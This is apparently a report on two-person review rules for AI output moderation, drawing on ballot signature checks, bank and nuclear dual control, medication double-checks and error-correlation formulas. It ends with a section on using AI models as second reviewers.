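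Ratings can help a company tell whether reviewers are applying different standards or are careless or confused. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) measures how consistently people's scores respond to the severity of a violation. Someone who gives low scores overall, but still scores severe cases above mild ones, probably has a more lenient standard. Someone whose scores bear little relation to severity is more likely to be careless or confused. Any such measure needs a ranking of severity to start from, and if that ranking comes from the majority, a minority with a coherent but different view may look inconsistent.

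Reviewers should apply the company's standard equally to all users, and the company can test whether they do even when people disagree about the standard. If reviewers block the same conversation more often when the user is called Jamal than when he is called James, and the name has no bearing on the risk, they are making an error under any definition of harm.

### Why a similar second reviewer leaves the bias in place

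We can use the acceptance rates from the experiment by Herndon and colleagues to estimate how adding a second reviewer would affect bias. Suppose that the names caused the whole gap in acceptance rates. A single reviewer then wrongly rejects 45.0 percent of valid signatures under Hispanic names and 39.5 percent under White names. Add a second reviewer with the same error rates, and reject a signature only if both reviewers reject it. If their errors are independent, the pair wrongly rejects 20.3 percent of valid signatures under Hispanic names (0.45²) and 15.6 percent under White names (0.395²).

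| Rule | Hispanic names | White names | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 45.0% | 39.5% | 5.5 | 1.14 |
| Both must reject | 20.3% | 15.6% | 4.6 | 1.30 |
| Either can reject | 69.8% | 63.4% | 6.4 | 1.10 |

Requiring two rejections more than halves the mistakes in both groups, which is a real benefit. But the gap narrows by less than one point, and the ratio between the groups grows. In general, if one reviewer rejects the two groups at rates *p* and *q*, requiring two independent rejections multiplies the gap by (*p* + *q*) and squares the ratio:

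*p*² − *q*² = (*p* − *q*)(*p* + *q*)

*p*² ÷ *q*² = (*p* ÷ *q*)²

When both rates are low, the gap in percentage points nearly disappears while the ratio becomes large. If the wrongful rejection rates were 2 and 1 percent, two independent reviewers would reduce them to 0.04 and 0.01 percent. People in the disadvantaged group would then be four times as likely to be wrongly rejected, up from twice as likely, but their group would have 196 fewer wrongful rejections per 10,000 people. A company should report the ratio, the gap and the rates themselves, because the ratio alone would make this change look harmful and the gap alone would make the bias look almost solved.

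Independent errors are also the favourable case. If the second reviewer makes the same mistakes as the first, neither rate changes. If the two reviewers distrust the same names or are unfamiliar with the same style of handwriting, the result will probably fall between these two cases.

A second reviewer who is unaffected by names does better, but cannot undo the first reviewer's bias. Suppose the second reviewer rejects 39.5 percent of valid signatures whatever the name. If both reviewers must reject a signature and their errors are independent, the combined rejection rates are 17.8 percent for Hispanic names and 15.6 percent for White names. The gap falls to 2.2 points, but the ratio stays at 1.14 because the first reviewer still sends a larger share of valid signatures with Hispanic names to the second. Removing the influence of names from both reviewers would bring both rates to 15.6 percent.

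Washington already reviews many challenged signatures a second time. The data from Allard and colleagues imply that on further review, county staff accepted about 15 percent of White voters' challenged ballots and about 13 percent of Hispanic voters' without needing the voter to respond to a notice. The second review therefore did not narrow the gap left by the first. These challenges include unsigned envelopes, which a second reviewer usually can't fix, so the figures don't isolate staff bias.

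### Hiding names, mixing panels and auditing by group

If names influence reviewers, the simplest remedy is to hide them. In Washington, signature checkers see the voter's printed name on the ballot declaration and on their screens, but Herndon and colleagues note that many signatures are legible enough to reveal the name even if the printed one were hidden. A company can more easily hide a user's name, photograph and location, but the user's language and the content of the conversation will often reveal much of the same information. Some details also matter to the decision. For example, a reviewer judging a threat may need to know that the user lives near the intended victim.

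A reasonable compromise is to have reviewers give a first verdict without seeing personal details, then show them only the details that the policy treats as relevant. If verdicts often change after this second step, the company can check whether the details justified the changes. Neither of Herndon's experiments included a condition without names, so they do not show how much hiding names would help. A company could find out by hiding names from a random half of its reviewers.

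If an age disparity arises because young people's signatures are still changing, election offices need more samples and newer ones. Hiding names would not reduce that disparity. The Washington State Auditor recommended that counties collect and keep more signatures for each voter. For a flagged conversation, the equivalent may be to show the reviewer more of the user's earlier messages, so that the reviewer can see how that person normally jokes or argues.

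Mixed panels are better suited to disagreements about harm, because people from different backgrounds may know different slang or recognise different insults. They are less certain to reduce bias against a group. Herndon and colleagues cite a survey in which 95 percent of local election officials were White, and argue that such a workforce may share blind spots. But their experiment did not use panels, and Herndon's later experiment had only White participants. Ethnicity is also a crude guide to how a reviewer judges, so a company should choose panel members partly by their results on test items.

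How a panel reaches its verdict matters as much as who sits on it. If only one of five reviewers recognises a coded threat, a majority vote gives the same result as if that reviewer had been absent. A mixed panel contributes more than it would through a simple vote if dissenters give a short reason and factual disagreements go to someone who knows the dialect or community.

Neither remedy shows whether bias has fallen, so a company also needs audits by group. Comparing block rates is a start, but they can differ between groups even when the reviewer is unbiased. For example, a reviewer might miss 20 percent of harmful outputs and block 10 percent of harmless ones, whoever the user is. If 10 percent of one group's flagged outputs are harmful and 5 percent of another's are, this reviewer will block 17 percent of the first group's outputs and 13.5 percent of the second's. Equal block rates could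 also hide unequal errors. The audit should therefore use test items to compare false blocks and false clears separately across groups.

The most informative test items come in matched versions that differ only in the user's name or another detail that should not matter. Each reviewer should see only one version, chosen at random, because someone who saw both might realize it was a test. The audit also needs many different items, for the same reason that 24 signature pairs were too few.

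Even then, small biases take a lot of data to find. An audit needs about 1,260 independent verdicts on each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap between error rates of 45.0 and 39.5 percent, and about 3,800 for a gap between 12 and 10 percent. No single reviewer will judge that many test items in a reasonable time, so an audit can usually detect bias only in a team as a whole.

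Real cases are harder to sort into groups, because a company often doesn't know its users' ethnicity. The auditor predicted race from surname and address, a method that is fairly accurate for large groups but poor for Native American and multiracial people. An AI company may have neither surnames nor addresses, and users may reasonably object to being classified. Language is easier to observe and may reveal a similar problem. In King County, which includes Seattle, voters who used a translated ballot had 56 percent higher odds of a signature mismatch than those who used an English one, after the auditor accounted for other differences.

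An audit should also compare review teams. The auditor found larger differences between counties than between racial groups. After accounting for voters' characteristics, the odds of a mismatch rejection were about 18 times as high in two counties as in Yakima County. If an AI company sends different languages or regions to different teams, a stricter team can create a demographic gap even if none of its members discriminates. Giving all the teams some of the same test items would show whether some are stricter, and agreeing on a common threshold would probably do more to close the gap than hiding names.

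## What two-person rules protect against and how to write one

A second reviewer can catch the first one's errors, but will usually repeat a bias they share. Banks, armed forces and computer administrators also use dual control, which requires two authorised people for an action, to stop one person from abusing a power or being forced to abuse it. A company that reviews AI outputs could need either kind of protection. A reviewer may honestly mistake a joke for a threat. They may also clear a friend's account, ban a journalist they dislike, or release a dangerous output because somebody has threatened their family.

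### Mistakes and abuse need different rules

US bank regulators have long justified two-person rules as protection against both error and fraud. The FDIC's *Risk Management Manual of Examination Policies* (2004) explains that when two people take part in a transaction, the work of one serves as proof of the other's accuracy, and fraud becomes much less likely. Using an FDIC checklist, examiners check whether staff count currency shipments under dual control and whether two employees open the bags that customers deposit after hours.

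Catching mistakes and preventing theft can require different procedures for the same bag of cash. To catch counting mistakes, a second employee can recount the cash an hour later, preferably without knowing the first total. But a recount cannot show whether the first employee pocketed a banknote before writing that total down. To prevent theft, both employees have to open the bag together, even though people who count together may accept each other's mistakes.

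The US military applies a stricter version to nuclear weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013, since replaced by a newer edition) aims to ensure that a lone individual "cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". Both people must be certified under a programme that screens staff for reliability. They must also know the task's safety requirements and be able to detect a wrong act promptly, because a partner who doesn't understand the task cannot tell when to intervene. The Air Force counts it as a violation when a lone person in a protected area has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they touch nothing. The rule has an exception for emergencies that immediately threaten people's safety or the weapon's security.

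NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* describes dual authorisation, in which certain commands run only after two authorised people approve them. It presents this as protection against insiders and suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder. For automated content filters, it recommends using two filters built on different code. Rotating staff would not help if every reviewer misunderstood the policy in the same way. If one administrator could switch off both filters, the second would not protect against that person.

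Checking a sample of decisions is much better at finding mistakes than at preventing abuse. If a company rechecks 2 percent of cleared cases, it will eventually notice a reviewer who often misreads the policy, but a reviewer who clears one friend's account has a 98 percent chance of escaping the check. A rule against abuse therefore has to cover every instance of the dangerous action, and the reviewer must not be able to choose a friendly partner or bypass the software that enforces the rule.

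A company that wants both protections can have two people judge a case separately and let the software act only after both approve. This catches more mistakes than having them review the case together, if separate judgements are in fact more independent.

### How to combine two verdicts

A two-person rule is incomplete unless it specifies which action requires agreement, because either person can prevent that action by refusing. Requiring two people to agree to ban an account therefore protects against false blocks, while requiring two people to approve a coding agent's command protects against false clears.

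The reviewer in the running example misses 20 percent of harmful outputs and blocks 10 percent of harmless ones. Suppose a second reviewer has the same error rates and the two make their mistakes independently. If both must agree to block an output, they block only 1 percent of harmless outputs (0.10²), because both have to be wrong. But they also block only 64 percent of harmful outputs (0.80²), so false clears rise from 20 to 36 percent.

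If either can block, the effects reverse. A harmful output gets through only when both miss it, 4 percent of the time (0.20²). A harmless one gets through only when both clear it, 81 percent of the time (0.90²), so false blocks rise to 19 percent. For 1,000 flagged outputs, 50 of them harmful, the results are:

| Rule | Harmful outputs cleared | Harmless outputs blocked | Blocks that are correct |
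|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| Both must agree to block | 18 | 9.5 | 77% |
| Either can block | 2 | 180.5 | 21% |

Neither rule is more accurate in every respect. Requiring two people to block gives a company much better grounds for each ban but lets through almost twice as many harmful outputs as one reviewer would.

Both rules can work as a one-sided second review, in which the second reviewer sees only the outputs that received one of the two verdicts. If both reviewers must agree to block an output, the second needs to see only the 135 that the first blocked, because any output the first clears can no longer be blocked. If either reviewer can block an output, the second needs to see the 865 that the first cleared, which is far more work.

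The choice between the rules depends on how bad a false clear is compared with a false block. Compared with one reviewer, requiring two people to block adds 8 false clears and prevents 85.5 false blocks. Letting either person block prevents 8 false clears and adds 85.5 false blocks. The two rules do equal harm if a false clear is 85.5 ÷ 8, or about 10.7, times as bad as a false block. Requiring both to block does less harm below that ratio, and letting either block does less harm above it.

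With *b*, *m* and *f* again standing for the base rate, the miss rate and the false-block rate, the general formula is:

break-even ratio = (1 − *b*) × *f*(1 − *f*) ÷ [*b* × *m*(1 − *m*)]

The ratio depends heavily on the base rate. With the same error rates, it is about 2.3 when 20 percent of the queue is harmful and about 112 when 0.5 percent is. When harm is rare, a company needs a much stronger reason to let either reviewer block an output alone, because nearly all the extra blocked outputs will be harmless.

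A third reviewer who settles disagreements can reduce both kinds of error. If that person has the same error rates as the other two and errs independently, false clears fall to 10.4 percent and false blocks to 2.8 percent. In the running example, this arrangement does less harm than either two-person rule if a false clear is between about 1.3 and 48 times as bad as a false block. It requires two reviews of every output and a third for about 19 percent of them.

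### Washington, California and Colorado

In Washington State, one person can accept a ballot signature but cannot reject it. The Washington Administrative Code's *Initial and secondary review of ballot declaration signatures*, in the version that took effect on 6 July 2024, sets out the steps:

1. The first reviewer must accept the signature unless it has "multiple, significant, and obvious discrepancies" from those on file. An acceptance normally ends the check.
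2. If the first reviewer does not accept it, a different person with signature training must review it.
3. If the second reviewer also finds multiple, significant and obvious discrepancies, the county must tell the voter how to fix the problem. The voter can still save the ballot at this point.

A county may use approved software for the first check, and no person has to look at a signature the software accepts. If the software does not accept a signature, the county must start the manual process, so software alone cannot reject it. The Washington Secretary of State (2024) also requires that the second review not be automated and that reviewers document their decisions.

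The county can review a signature it has not accepted more than twice, for example if it learns of a reasonable explanation for the differences. The rules provide few ways to review an accepted signature again. Officials can refer a ballot with a matching signature to the canvassing board, which rules on disputed ballots, only if they have clear evidence of fraud beyond the signature, such as a confession.

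Most of the protection against forged signatures therefore depends on the first check. The Washington Administrative Code's *Examination of signature verification system* requires the software to have a setting at which it will not accept a signature that a trained worker should refuse. This requirement is sensible, but counties need to test the setting with forged signatures, because the second reviewer never sees signatures that the software accepts.

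California and Colorado make rejection even harder. Counsel Stack's *§ 3019*, which reproduces California's law as amended in 2025, requires two additional officials to each confirm the first official's doubts "beyond a reasonable doubt". The California Secretary of State's *California Code of Regulations* also requires them to be unanimous. In Colorado, after the first judge finds a mismatch, two election judges from different parties compare the signatures simultaneously, according to the statute published by FindLaw and current to January 2025.

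| | Washington | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who must reject, including the first | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Later reviewers | One other trained person | Two more officials | Two judges from different parties |
| Standard for later reviewers | Multiple, significant, obvious discrepancies | The same, beyond a reasonable doubt | Signatures do not match |
| Result if later reviewers disagree | Only one later reviewer | Accept | Accept |

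If reviewers make mistakes independently and at the rates in the running example, requiring three rejections would reduce false blocks to 0.1 percent and raise false clears to 48.8 percent. These figures are not estimates for election offices, whose error rates are unknown. California's higher standard of proof should reduce false blocks and raise false clears further, because it makes the later officials more reluctant to reject.

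Such a strong preference for accepting signatures is easier to defend when few are invalid. At Street's base rate of 0.225 percent, and with the running example's error rates, requiring a second rejection would do less harm unless accepting an invalid signature was at least about 250 times as bad as wrongly doubting a valid one.

Colorado's rule also seems designed to prevent abuse. A partisan judge cannot reject a rival's ballot without the agreement of a judge from another party, because the law treats any disagreement between them as a match. The same rule lets either judge accept a forged ballot that the other wants to reject. Because the two judges look at the signature together, one may influence the other, so the 48.8 percent figure is even less certain here than in California.

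The states also differ in what a voter must do after these reviews to have the ballot counted. In California, the voter returns a signed statement, and officials compare that signature with the ones on file, so a voter whose signature has changed could fail again. In Colorado, the voter confirms having returned the ballot and sends a copy of an identity document, which gives officials a different kind of evidence. But if a Colorado voter does not reply, the county sends the signatures to the district attorney for investigation, so a mistaken mismatch can lead to an investigation as well as a lost vote.

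### Rejections in Maricopa County

Signature checks in Maricopa County, Arizona's largest, show why the number of rejections is a poor measure of a review rule. Votebeat, a news organisation that covers elections, found that rejections for mismatched signatures tripled from 586 in the 2020 general election to 1,798 in 2022. Between the two elections, Recorder Stephen Richer, the official responsible for checking signatures, had made the process stricter. First reviewers typically saw three signatures on file instead of one, managers checked the signatures that reviewers doubted, and the county audited 2 percent of those they approved.

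First reviewers flagged just over 1 percent of signatures as mismatched in both elections, even though the timing suggests that stricter review caused the increase. The larger change was in the share of signature problems left unresolved after voters had a chance to fix them. In 2020 voters fixed about 24,000 of 26,000 missing or mismatched signatures, leaving 8 percent unresolved. In 2022 they fixed about 15,500 of 18,500, leaving 16 percent. At times in 2020 the county had 40 people working on these cases, compared with five or six in 2022.

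These figures do not explain the whole increase. Unresolved cases rose by about half, while mismatch rejections tripled. Managers may have confirmed more of the first reviewers' doubts, or voters may have become less likely to fix mismatches in particular. Without separate counts for each stage, nobody can tell how much the stricter review contributed.

Richer's successor, Justin Heap, changed the process again after taking office in January 2025. According to Votebeat's *Arizona’s Maricopa County reports higher rate of ballot rejections for mismatched signatures*, workers from both parties now examine each signature together, and a supervisor decides whether a questionable one needs a third level of examination. Heap said that under the earlier process, a single worker reviewed 250 to 500 envelopes at a time, rechecked the same batch and passed any doubtful signatures to a supervisor.

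In November 2025, the county rejected 5,903 ballots for mismatches, or 0.84 percent, compared with 0.40 percent in the 2024 general election. Heap and his staff suggested that the all-mail local election had brought out people who rarely vote by mail and have only one signature on file, which could explain part of the difference. The bipartisan pairs cannot have caused the earlier rise, from 0.14 percent in 2022 to 0.40 percent in 2024, because they did not exist yet.

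Ballot rejections rose above their 2022 level again in the November 2026 midterms. Focal News' *Maricopa County Certifies Election After Record-Setting Count* (2026) quotes Supervisor Thomas Galvin's count of 6,089 ballots rejected for signature issues, compared with roughly 1,800 in 2022, when turnout was similar. *Why more Maricopa County mail ballots were rejected compared to 2022* (Beck, 2026) also reports a higher rejection rate. If the new count includes unsigned envelopes, the comparable 2022 figure is about 3,100, and rejections doubled rather than tripled.

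Heap argues that the increase shows the office is now verifying signatures correctly, while PBS's *Arizona midterms begin with spotlight on largest county's controversial election system* reports concern that the new process could reject eligible voters' ballots. The counts alone cannot show whether the rejections were correct. When Votebeat wrote to all 1,798 voters whose ballots the county had rejected in 2022, 15 replied, and two of the replies revealed that someone else had signed the envelope, so those two rejections were correct. But 15 replies are far too few to estimate how often the county was wrong, and voters with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

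Heap's account also leaves out whether one partner's doubt is enough to send a signature from the first stage to a supervisor, or whether both must doubt it. If one is enough, the pair will flag more signatures than one person would. At the running example's error rates, independent partners would flag 19 percent of valid signatures under that rule, and 1 percent if both had to be doubtful. Colorado's statute does specify what happens when the pair disagrees.

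### Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, which includes systems that compare faces in a crowd with a database. Under Article 14(5), nobody using such a system may act on an identification until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires each of them to have the necessary competence, training and authority.

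If stopping or questioning a person counts as a block, this rule requires both reviewers to agree to block. It protects people whom the system has wrongly matched to someone on a list. It does not help find people whom the system has failed to match, and it will make reviewers reject more of the correct matches. At the error rates in the running example, two reviewers would confirm 1 percent of false matches, compared with 10 percent for one reviewer, but they would also confirm only 64 percent of true matches, compared with 80 percent.

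The requirement has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where a second verification is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to detention, and a person's protection could vary from one EU country to another.

According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 also postponed the start of the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date appears to cover remote biometric identification, because it applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III.

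Article 14(5) does not cover a company that reviews flagged conversations or a user who approves a coding agent's commands, so most AI companies that want a two-person rule will have to write their own.

### How to choose which verdict needs two people

A company can work through the choice in five steps, separately for each action that a reviewer can take:

1. **List what each verdict causes.** A "block" might pause a command for a minute, ban a user permanently or send the police to someone's home. These should be separate actions in the rule, because a company may want one person to be able to pause an account but two to ban it.
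2. **Decide whether the threat is error, abuse or both.** For abuse, ask which verdict a dishonest or threatened reviewer would want. Requiring two people to ban a user does not stop one reviewer from clearing a friend.
3. **Compare the two errors.** Estimate how many false blocks would be as bad as one false clear, and compare that number with the break-even ratio. A false block that the user can quickly appeal is less serious than one that is final. If the estimate is well below the ratio, require two people to block. If it is well above, require two people to clear.
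4. **Specify what happens without agreement.** The rule needs an outcome for a split verdict and for a second person who does not answer in time. A company that requires two people for both verdicts also needs a third reviewer or a temporary hold, because a split would otherwise produce no decision.
5. **Define who counts as the second person.** At a minimum, this should be someone else with the training to judge the case. For protection against abuse, the first reviewer should not be able to choose them, and neither should be able to change the software that enforces the rule.

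Suppose a coding agent wants to run a command that might wipe a database. If a wrongful pause wastes one minute and a wiped database destroys ten hours of work, a false clear is 600 times as bad as a false block. That is well above the running example's ratio of 10.7, so two people should have to approve the command, and either should be able to stop it. For a permanent ban, a company might decide that missing a violator is only five times as bad as banning an innocent user. That ratio is below 10.7, so two people should have to agree to the ban.

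A threat to someone's life is harder, because waiting for a second person can itself cause harm. NIST advises organisations to consider this risk before they require dual authorisation for urgent actions. Its catalogue also includes an audited override, which lets authorised people bypass a control in defined emergencies and leaves a record for later review. A rule for referring conversations to the police could combine the two:

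> Any reviewer may escalate a conversation immediately. Two trained reviewers must agree before the company contacts the police. If they disagree, the manager on duty decides within 30 minutes. If a reviewer believes someone will be attacked before a second person can read the conversation, the reviewer may contact the police alone. A second reviewer must examine the decision the same day.

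## How to keep the second review independent

Two reviewers seldom make mistakes independently, although the calculations for pairs have mostly assumed that they do. Some cases mislead almost everyone, and a second reviewer who knows the first verdict may follow it.

Few studies measure how often a second reviewer repeats the first one's error, but the FBI and Noblis handwriting study did. Hicklin and colleagues report that a second examiner repeated 7.9 percent of false matches. If errors were independent, the repeat rate would have been 3.1 percent, the overall false-match rate, so two examiners made this mistake together about 2.5 times as often as expected. For wrong exclusions, the repeat rate was 2.2 percent and the overall rate was 1.1 percent.

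A second examiner would still be very useful. In 10,000 comparisons of different writers, one examiner would make about 310 false matches, and a second would repeat about 24 of them. If their errors were independent, the second would repeat about 10. Hicklin and colleagues conclude that blind verification would detect most errors but not all. However, the second examiner answered "probably written" for another 11.7 percent of the false matches. If a laboratory counted that answer as support, the second examiner would back about 61 of the 310. A reviewer who can only clear or block is closer to that situation, because they cannot answer "probably".

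### Why people who never speak share mistakes

The examiners could not influence one another, so the extra shared errors must have come from the samples. Pairs of twins made up only 10 of the 102 different-writer sets, but they accounted for 32 of the 114 false matches, and for seven of the eight that examiners repeated when they saw a set again.

A few hard items are enough to make two reviewers' errors dependent. Suppose examiners made false matches on 8.7 percent of twin pairs and 2.5 percent of other pairs, and otherwise erred independently. A second examiner would then repeat 4.2 percent of false matches, instead of the 3.1 percent expected if all pairs were equally hard. Differences between individual pairs explain the rest of the rise to 7.9 percent. Forty-seven of the 102 sets drew no false matches, while one set of twins drew false matches from 27 percent of the examiners who saw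 it.

Fingerprint examiners show a similar pattern. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners on prints they had judged about seven months earlier, without telling them the prints were repeats. These examiners had wrongly excluded 8.8 percent of matching prints in the first test, and they repeated 30 percent of those errors on the retest. The researchers estimate that a different examiner would have repeated 19 percent.

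If somebody checked every exclusion, the error rate would fall from 8.8 percent to about 2.7 percent with the same examiner and 1.7 percent with a different one. A different examiner does better partly because a few people made a large share of the errors, so a randomly chosen colleague was usually more accurate. The same-examiner result is still encouraging for a small team in which only one reviewer reads a particular language. That person could look again later at cases that can wait, though a gap of days may work less well than one of seven months.

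### Double checks in a children's hospital

In a blind second review, the second person judges without knowing the first verdict. The handwriting and fingerprint examiners came close to this. Workplaces that ask for a blind review may instead get a primed check, in which the second person has already seen or heard the first verdict.

At a children's hospital in Sydney, researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medication. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses independently, and a flow chart set out what each nurse should do. Only 36 of those 3,563 doses, or 1.0 percent, received an independent check. For 92.5 percent, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, and the other 6.5 percent received an incomplete check or none.

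| Second check | Errors per 100 doses with a check | Errors per 100 doses without one | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 72 | 71 | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) |
| Optional | 29 | 37 | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that errors were less likely with a check. The required checks made no statistically significant difference, while the optional ones were associated with fewer and less serious errors. These results do not necessarily mean that checks work when nurses choose them and fail when a rule imposes them.

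The study cannot establish that, because nobody assigned the checks at random. Where the rule required a check, the comparison group was the 231 doses for which nurses skipped the check or didn't finish it. If these were mostly simple doses, they would have had fewer errors anyway, which would hide a real benefit of checking. The interval also includes a useful reduction in errors.

Bias could make the optional checks look more or less effective than they were. Nurses were more likely to ask for a check when they were not multitasking, and a nurse with time to fetch a colleague may also have had time to measure carefully. But a nurse who doubted a dose may have been more likely to ask, which would make the checked doses riskier than the rest. The researchers adjusted for 13 characteristics of the nurses, patients and circumstances, but could not record nurses' doubts.

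The study also does not show that independent checks would have worked better. Only 43 checks across all the doses were independent, so the researchers analysed them together with the primed ones. In an earlier randomised simulation, seven of 21 pairs of nurses who had to double-check found the planted errors, compared with two of 22 pairs who did not have to. This suggests some benefit, but the trial was small and most pairs in both groups missed the errors. In some double-checking pairs, the second nurse wrongly reassured a colleague who had voiced a concern.

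The clearest finding is that nurses followed the rule to involve a second person but almost never kept that person's judgement separate, as the rules also required. They had to find a colleague on a busy ward and check the same syringe together. A company that reviews AI outputs can make independence much easier, because its software controls what each reviewer sees.

### Dependence formulas from nuclear safety

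The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from a 1983 handbook for nuclear power plants, offers five levels of dependence for estimating how likely a second safeguard is to fail once the first has failed. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, give the formula for each level. In the table, *k* is the chance that the second person errs if the two are independent. The third column shows the results for the handwriting study's false-match rate, and the last shows them for the running example, in which 50 outputs are harmful and each reviewer misses 20 percent of them.

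| Dependence | Chance that the second person errs after the first has | Result when *k* is 3.1% | Harmful outputs both miss, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 3.1% | 2 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) ÷ 20 | 7.9% | 2.4 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) ÷ 7 | 16.9% | 3.1 |
| High | (1 + *k*) ÷ 2 | 51.6% | 6 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10 |

All five are versions of one formula, in which *a* is the degree of dependence:

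chance of a repeated error = *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*

The handbook sets *a* at 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete. The low-dependence formula raises 3.1 percent to 7.9 percent, which is the repeat rate Hicklin and colleagues measured, though the match is probably a coincidence. For the wrong exclusions in the fingerprint study, *a* is about 0.11, between low and moderate. Yang and Park note that the handbook gave no documented basis for its values and advised readers to revise them when data became available, but engineers have used them unchanged for four decades.

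Yang and Park made a preliminary attempt to replace the old values by testing student operators on a simulated nuclear plant. Their estimates of *a* ranged from 20 to 100 percent across eight pairs of actions. However, each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which a student failed at both actions. The same student also performed both actions in each pair, so the estimates provide little evidence about two separate reviewers.

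A newer method from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, doesn't use a fixed list of levels. An analyst works out how the first failure changes the circumstances of the second action, then recalculates the chance that the second action fails. In AI review, one such change would be a misleading note the first reviewer left on a case.

When two reviewers have the same error rate, *a* equals the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for reviewers with different error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation of ρ:

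chance that both err = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

The correlation is safer to apply to another job than a ratio such as "2.5 times as often", because the ratio changes with the error rate. With an error rate of 3.1 percent, a correlation of 0.05 makes a repeated error about 2.5 times as likely as independence predicts. With an error rate of 20 percent, the same correlation makes it only 1.2 times as likely, raising the chance from 20 to 24 percent.

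Dependence also changes the case for each two-person rule. If both reviewers must agree to block an output, independent errors give 1 percent false blocks and 36 percent false clears. At the high level of dependence, the figures are 5.5 and 28 percent, closer to one reviewer's 10 and 20 percent. As two reviewers become more alike, the pair's error rates approach those of one reviewer, but the review still costs twice as much.

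### Sagan's argument that redundancy can backfire

In the cases discussed so far, a dependent second reviewer was at worst useless. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that extra people can also make a system less safe. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US government to post more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan gave three reasons why this might reduce security.

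Sagan gives three reasons why adding guards may not improve security. The first is common-mode error, in which a single fault defeats several safeguards at once. For example, each new guard is another person who might help a thief from the inside. The second is social shirking, in which people make less effort because they expect someone else to catch what they miss. The third is overcompensation, in which an organisation takes greater risks because it feels safer.

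Adding a second reviewer could cause three problems in AI review. A second reviewer is one more person who reads a user's private conversation and could leak it. A first reviewer who knows that a colleague checks every block may stop reading closely before blocking. A company might also raise reviewers' quotas, or release a riskier product, because two people now look at each serious case.

Shirking can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose one attentive reviewer misses 20 percent of harmful outputs. If either of two reviewers can block an output and their errors are independent, each would have to miss more than about 45 percent before the pair did worse than that one reviewer (0.45² is about 0.20). If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the threshold falls to 33 percent. A rise from 20 to 33 percent would reflect a large drop in effort, but a conceivable one for people who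 believe that their work makes no difference.

The replies to Sagan mostly concern how widely the argument applies. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect one another's performance, unlike spare parts in a machine, and noted that the same issue arises wherever people have safety-critical jobs. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards. Common-mode error made the system backfire and shirking made this worse, but overcompensation did not cause a backfire. The simulation assumes that guards behave as Sagan supposed, so it is not evidence that they do.

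Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, distinguished failures that cause one another from failures that share an outside cause. When the first verdict primes the second reviewer, the first person's mistake helps to produce the second's. Twins' handwriting is an example of an outside cause. Hiding the first verdict can prevent a mistake from spreading, but it doesn't help with a case that would fool both reviewers separately.

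Sagan's argument is a good reason to monitor how the first reviewer's work changes after a second is added, but a weak reason to refuse a second reviewer. A company can compare each person's errors on test items before and after the change, and can score reviewers individually so that one reviewer's work doesn't conceal the other's poor performance.

### An AI model as the second reviewer

An AI model can give a second verdict within seconds, and it doesn't receive the first reviewer's decision unless the software includes it in the model's instructions. But a model has usually flagged the output already, so a similar model's agreement may add little evidence.

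The best evidence on this comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which tested people and models on 3,957 safety-related questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. The researchers chose tasks that were difficult for models. The most common answer among groups of three people was right 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 65.3 percent for Anthropic's Sonnet model.

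People and models made partly different mistakes. The correlation between their errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) found a wider gap when people and models tried to spot synthetic legal evidence. The correlation between two models' correctness ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, while the correlation between people's correctness and any one model's ranged from 0.26 to 0.34.

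A person and a model therefore probably make a better pair than two models. These results do not show that a model is a better partner than a second person, because that depends on how often two people make the same mistakes on the same task. The correlation of about 0.05 from the handwriting study is not a reliable estimate of this, because it comes from a different task with much lower error rates.

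Adding more models helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies to judge how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where *n* is the number of judges:

independent votes = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

Nine models are worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never all have been wrong together. By the same formula, a person and a model with a correlation of 0.41 are worth about 1.4 independent votes. Kohli estimates that ten people would provide between four and six. However, the right answers in this test were the majority view of 100 people, which may make the human panel look better than it is.

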